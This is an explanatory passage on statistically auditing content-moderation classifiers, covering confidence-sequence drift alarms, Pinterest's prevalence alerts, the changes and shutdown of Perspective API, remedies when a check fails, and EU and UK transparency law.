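### Monitoring after every label

A confidence sequence lets an auditor check the results as often as they like. It is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees this only for a single sample whose size was chosen in advance. In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recalculated an ordinary confidence limit as data arrived. The share of runs in which the limit had been wrong at some point soon exceeded the nominal 10%. With a limit from a confidence sequence,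 that share stayed within 10%.

Their alarm rule compares two limits. It raises an alarm when

lower limit for the later period > upper limit for the base period + tolerance

The method needs true labels for a random subset of the later comments, but the labels can arrive late. It makes no assumption about the kind of drift. In a low-score sample, every violation is a classifier error, so the error rate the method tracks is m. The tolerance has to suit the size of m. Podkopaev and Ramdas used a tolerance of 5 percentage points in several tests, which would let an m of 1% rise to 6%.

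Confidence sequences can be built from bets. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a version that starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each label by

1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless comment, ε is the highest acceptable rate, and λ is the size of the bet. If ε is 1%, the best bet against a true rate of 2% is to set λ to 1.01. With that bet, each violation doubles the stake and each harmless comment shrinks it by about 1%. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, because the chance of it ever doing so is at most 5% if m stays at or below 1%.

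The table shows roughly how long this takes if the auditor has chosen the best λ for the new rate. The true averages are at least as long as those listed, because the stake usually overshoots 20 instead of landing exactly on it.

| True m | Average labels before an alarm | Time at 400 labels a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | at least 2,700 | 7 months |
| 2% | at least 770 | 2 months |
| 3% | at least 230 | 2 to 3 weeks |
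| 5% | at least 70 | 5 days |

A single test planned in advance needs about 790 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, so checking after every label requires few extra labels here. In practice, the auditor doesn't know the new rate and has to adjust λ along the way, which takes longer.

A long good period can delay the alarm. If m is 0.5% for a year, the fixed bet above loses so much that a later rise to 2% would take about 9,000 labels to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas's limit on the average rate since monitoring began has a similar weakness, because after ten months at 1% and two at 3%, the average is only 1.3%.

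Cao avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The method then guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, instead of at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. For an average of at least five years at 400 labels a month, the alarm level has to be 24,000 instead of 20. Detecting a doubling of m then takes about 2,600 labels, or more than six months. The guarantee is conservative, so false alarms should be rarer than once in five years.

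Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for each possible threshold. On Reddit, a labelled comment with an agreement score of 65 would count in the bets for thresholds of 70 and 80, but not for 60. Thresholds that set off an alarm are ruled out, and if none remain, changing the threshold is not enough to fix the classifier. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so an auditor who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best loses that guarantee.

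Labels from a model can speed up detection somewhat. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to one true label and 15 model-labelled items at each step. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A method without true labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the model passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530.

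These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a monitor with a lower chance would be slower. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms.

### Pinterest's alert rule

Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates come with an automatic alert. The system notifies an employee on call when prevalence shifts from one week to another by more than the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting. Dobi and colleagues calculate it by comparing two seven-day averages:

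minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × daily standard error

For three policy areas with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest detectable change is between 5% and 6.5% of the usual prevalence. For example, a prevalence of 1% would have to rise to about 1.06% to be detected.

The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent. If the errors on any two days of the same week had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of a weekly average would be about 1.7 times as large, so a 6% limit would have to rise to about 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

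An alert at this level also misses more changes than the 80% suggests, because a true change in prevalence equal to the minimum detectable effect will trigger it only about half the time. In return, false alarms are rare, because the limit is 2.8 standard errors and chance alone produces a larger change in about one comparison in 200. With weekly comparisons, that is roughly a 23% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

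A small low-score check is far less sensitive than this. By the same reasoning, two monthly samples of 400 with an m near 1% could detect only a change of about 2 percentage points, which would triple the rate.

After an alert, Pinterest's team relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts. Labelling errors tend to inflate low rates, so the team doesn't trust a sudden rise until the experts confirm it. If the labels were wrong, the team re-estimates the labeller's error rates and corrects the affected days. An auditor should do the same with the handful of violations behind a failed low-score check.

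### When someone else runs the classifier

An operator who uses another company's classifier may not know when it changes. Wu and Resnick found that after Perspective API's scores dropped in May 2022, a comment with a given score was more likely than before to strike readers as toxic. A platform with a fixed threshold would have flagged fewer comments and missed more toxic ones, although people were writing the same things.

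*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found no announcement that would explain how much published results changed when rescored. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that when researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. With this limit, an insult at the end of a long comment could not have raised its score.

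Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. After the closure, nobody will be able to verify the scores in those papers or apply the same classifier to later comments.

They advise researchers to save the scores for their datasets before the deadline, along with the query date, the threshold and the version, if available. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human labels or models with published weights and clear version numbers. Switching to another hosted service could recreate the problem. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers its latest model under a single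 name, and the model behind that name can change.

To connect an old classifier with its replacement, an auditor scores the same labelled comments with both. Suppose the r/videos auditor has 400 labelled comments from each side of the old threshold. In a pool of 10,000 comments, each labelled comment then stands for several others:

| | Labelled | Violations | Violations flagged by the new classifier | Comments per label |
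|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old classifier | 400 | 80 | 72 | 6.25 |
| Below the old threshold | 400 | 4 | 1 | 18.75 |

The new classifier catches an estimated 72 × 6.25 + 1 × 18.75 = 469 of 575 violations, so its recall is 82%, compared with 87% for the old one. Without the weights, recall would be 87% for the new classifier and 95% for the old one. The estimate is fragile, because flagging one more of the four missed violations would have raised the new classifier's recall to 85%.

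If both classifiers are available for a few weeks, the auditor can compare them using fewer labels. Violations that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference in how many they miss, so the auditor only needs to label random samples of the comments that one flags and the other doesn't. This shows which classifier misses more, but estimating how many violations both miss still requires a sample of comments from below both thresholds.

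### Responding to a failed check

Once an expert has confirmed the violations, the operator can lower the threshold, recalibrate the scores, retrain the classifier, correct past estimates, or combine these steps.

**Lowering the threshold** is quickest. Suppose that, as in the earlier sampling example, 6.4% of the tenth of below-threshold comments nearest the threshold are violations, compared with 0.4% of the rest. Flagging that tenth would change the r/videos figures as follows:

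| | Comments flagged | Violations flagged | Precision | m | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 2,500 | 500 | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| Lower threshold | 3,250 | 548 | 17% | 0.4% | 5% |

Moderators would read 750 more comments to find 48 more violations, about 16 comments per violation instead of five. A platform that hides flagged comments automatically would hide another 702 harmless ones. If the missed violations have very low scores because the classifier doesn't recognise them, finding each one would mean flagging many more comments. For example, if violations were spread evenly below the threshold, the same 750 comments would contain only seven or eight.

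**Recalibrating** means re-estimating the calibration curve with new labels. This can correct a prevalence estimate and help in choosing a new threshold, but the classifier normally still ranks the comments in the same order, so it doesn't get better at telling violations from harmless comments. The labels have to come from the platform being checked, because the same score can mean different things on different platforms. Wu and Resnick found that a Perspective score of 0.5 meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

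**Retraining** can teach the classifier new kinds of violation, but it takes many examples. A low-score sample of 400 comments might contain only five violations, so the operator has to find more through user reports and targeted searches. Training on moderators' recent removals is risky if moderators mostly see flagged comments, because the new classifier would learn to miss the same violations as the old one. The retrained classifier also needs its own base-period check, with labels kept out of its training data.

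**Correcting past estimates** is necessary if the operator has published prevalence figures that assumed a lower m. If a quarter of comments were flagged and m was 2% instead of 1%, prevalence was 0.75 percentage points higher than reported. Finding when m rose is harder. If a check passed in January and failed in July, the auditor can label saved comments from April to see which half of the period contains the change, then repeat the process within that half. With small samples, this method can date only a large change. Pinterest keeps its sampled items and their labels, so its team can recalculate old figures.

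### What the law requires

Since 17 February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online services to publish yearly reports on their moderation, according to the European Commission. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation and to describe any safeguards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates for the reports.

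An accuracy figure can hide most of the missed violations that a low-score check is meant to find. If accuracy means the share of comments classified correctly, the r/videos classifiers score 79%. A classifier that flagged nothing would score about 94%, because that share of comments is harmless.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require platforms to report recall or prevalence. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless" and writes that companies already use measures such as precision and recall internally. Counts of removals and successful appeals are a poor substitute for these measures. In late 2024, Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million, and successful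 appeals more than doubled. The appeals suggest that Meta wrongly removed more posts, but they don't show how many violations it missed.

The Act also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. People can complain when a platform rejects their report of a post, so a human will review some missed violations, but only those that a user has noticed and pursued.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act (2023) leaves more to the regulator, Ofcom, which sends services in the Act's top categories a yearly notice of what their transparency reports must contain. Services must also reassess the risks before any significant change to their design or operation, which could include replacing a classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the duties in both laws depend on someone being able to measure harmful content. Neither Act itself requires a platform to label a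 random sample of the comments its classifier did not flag.
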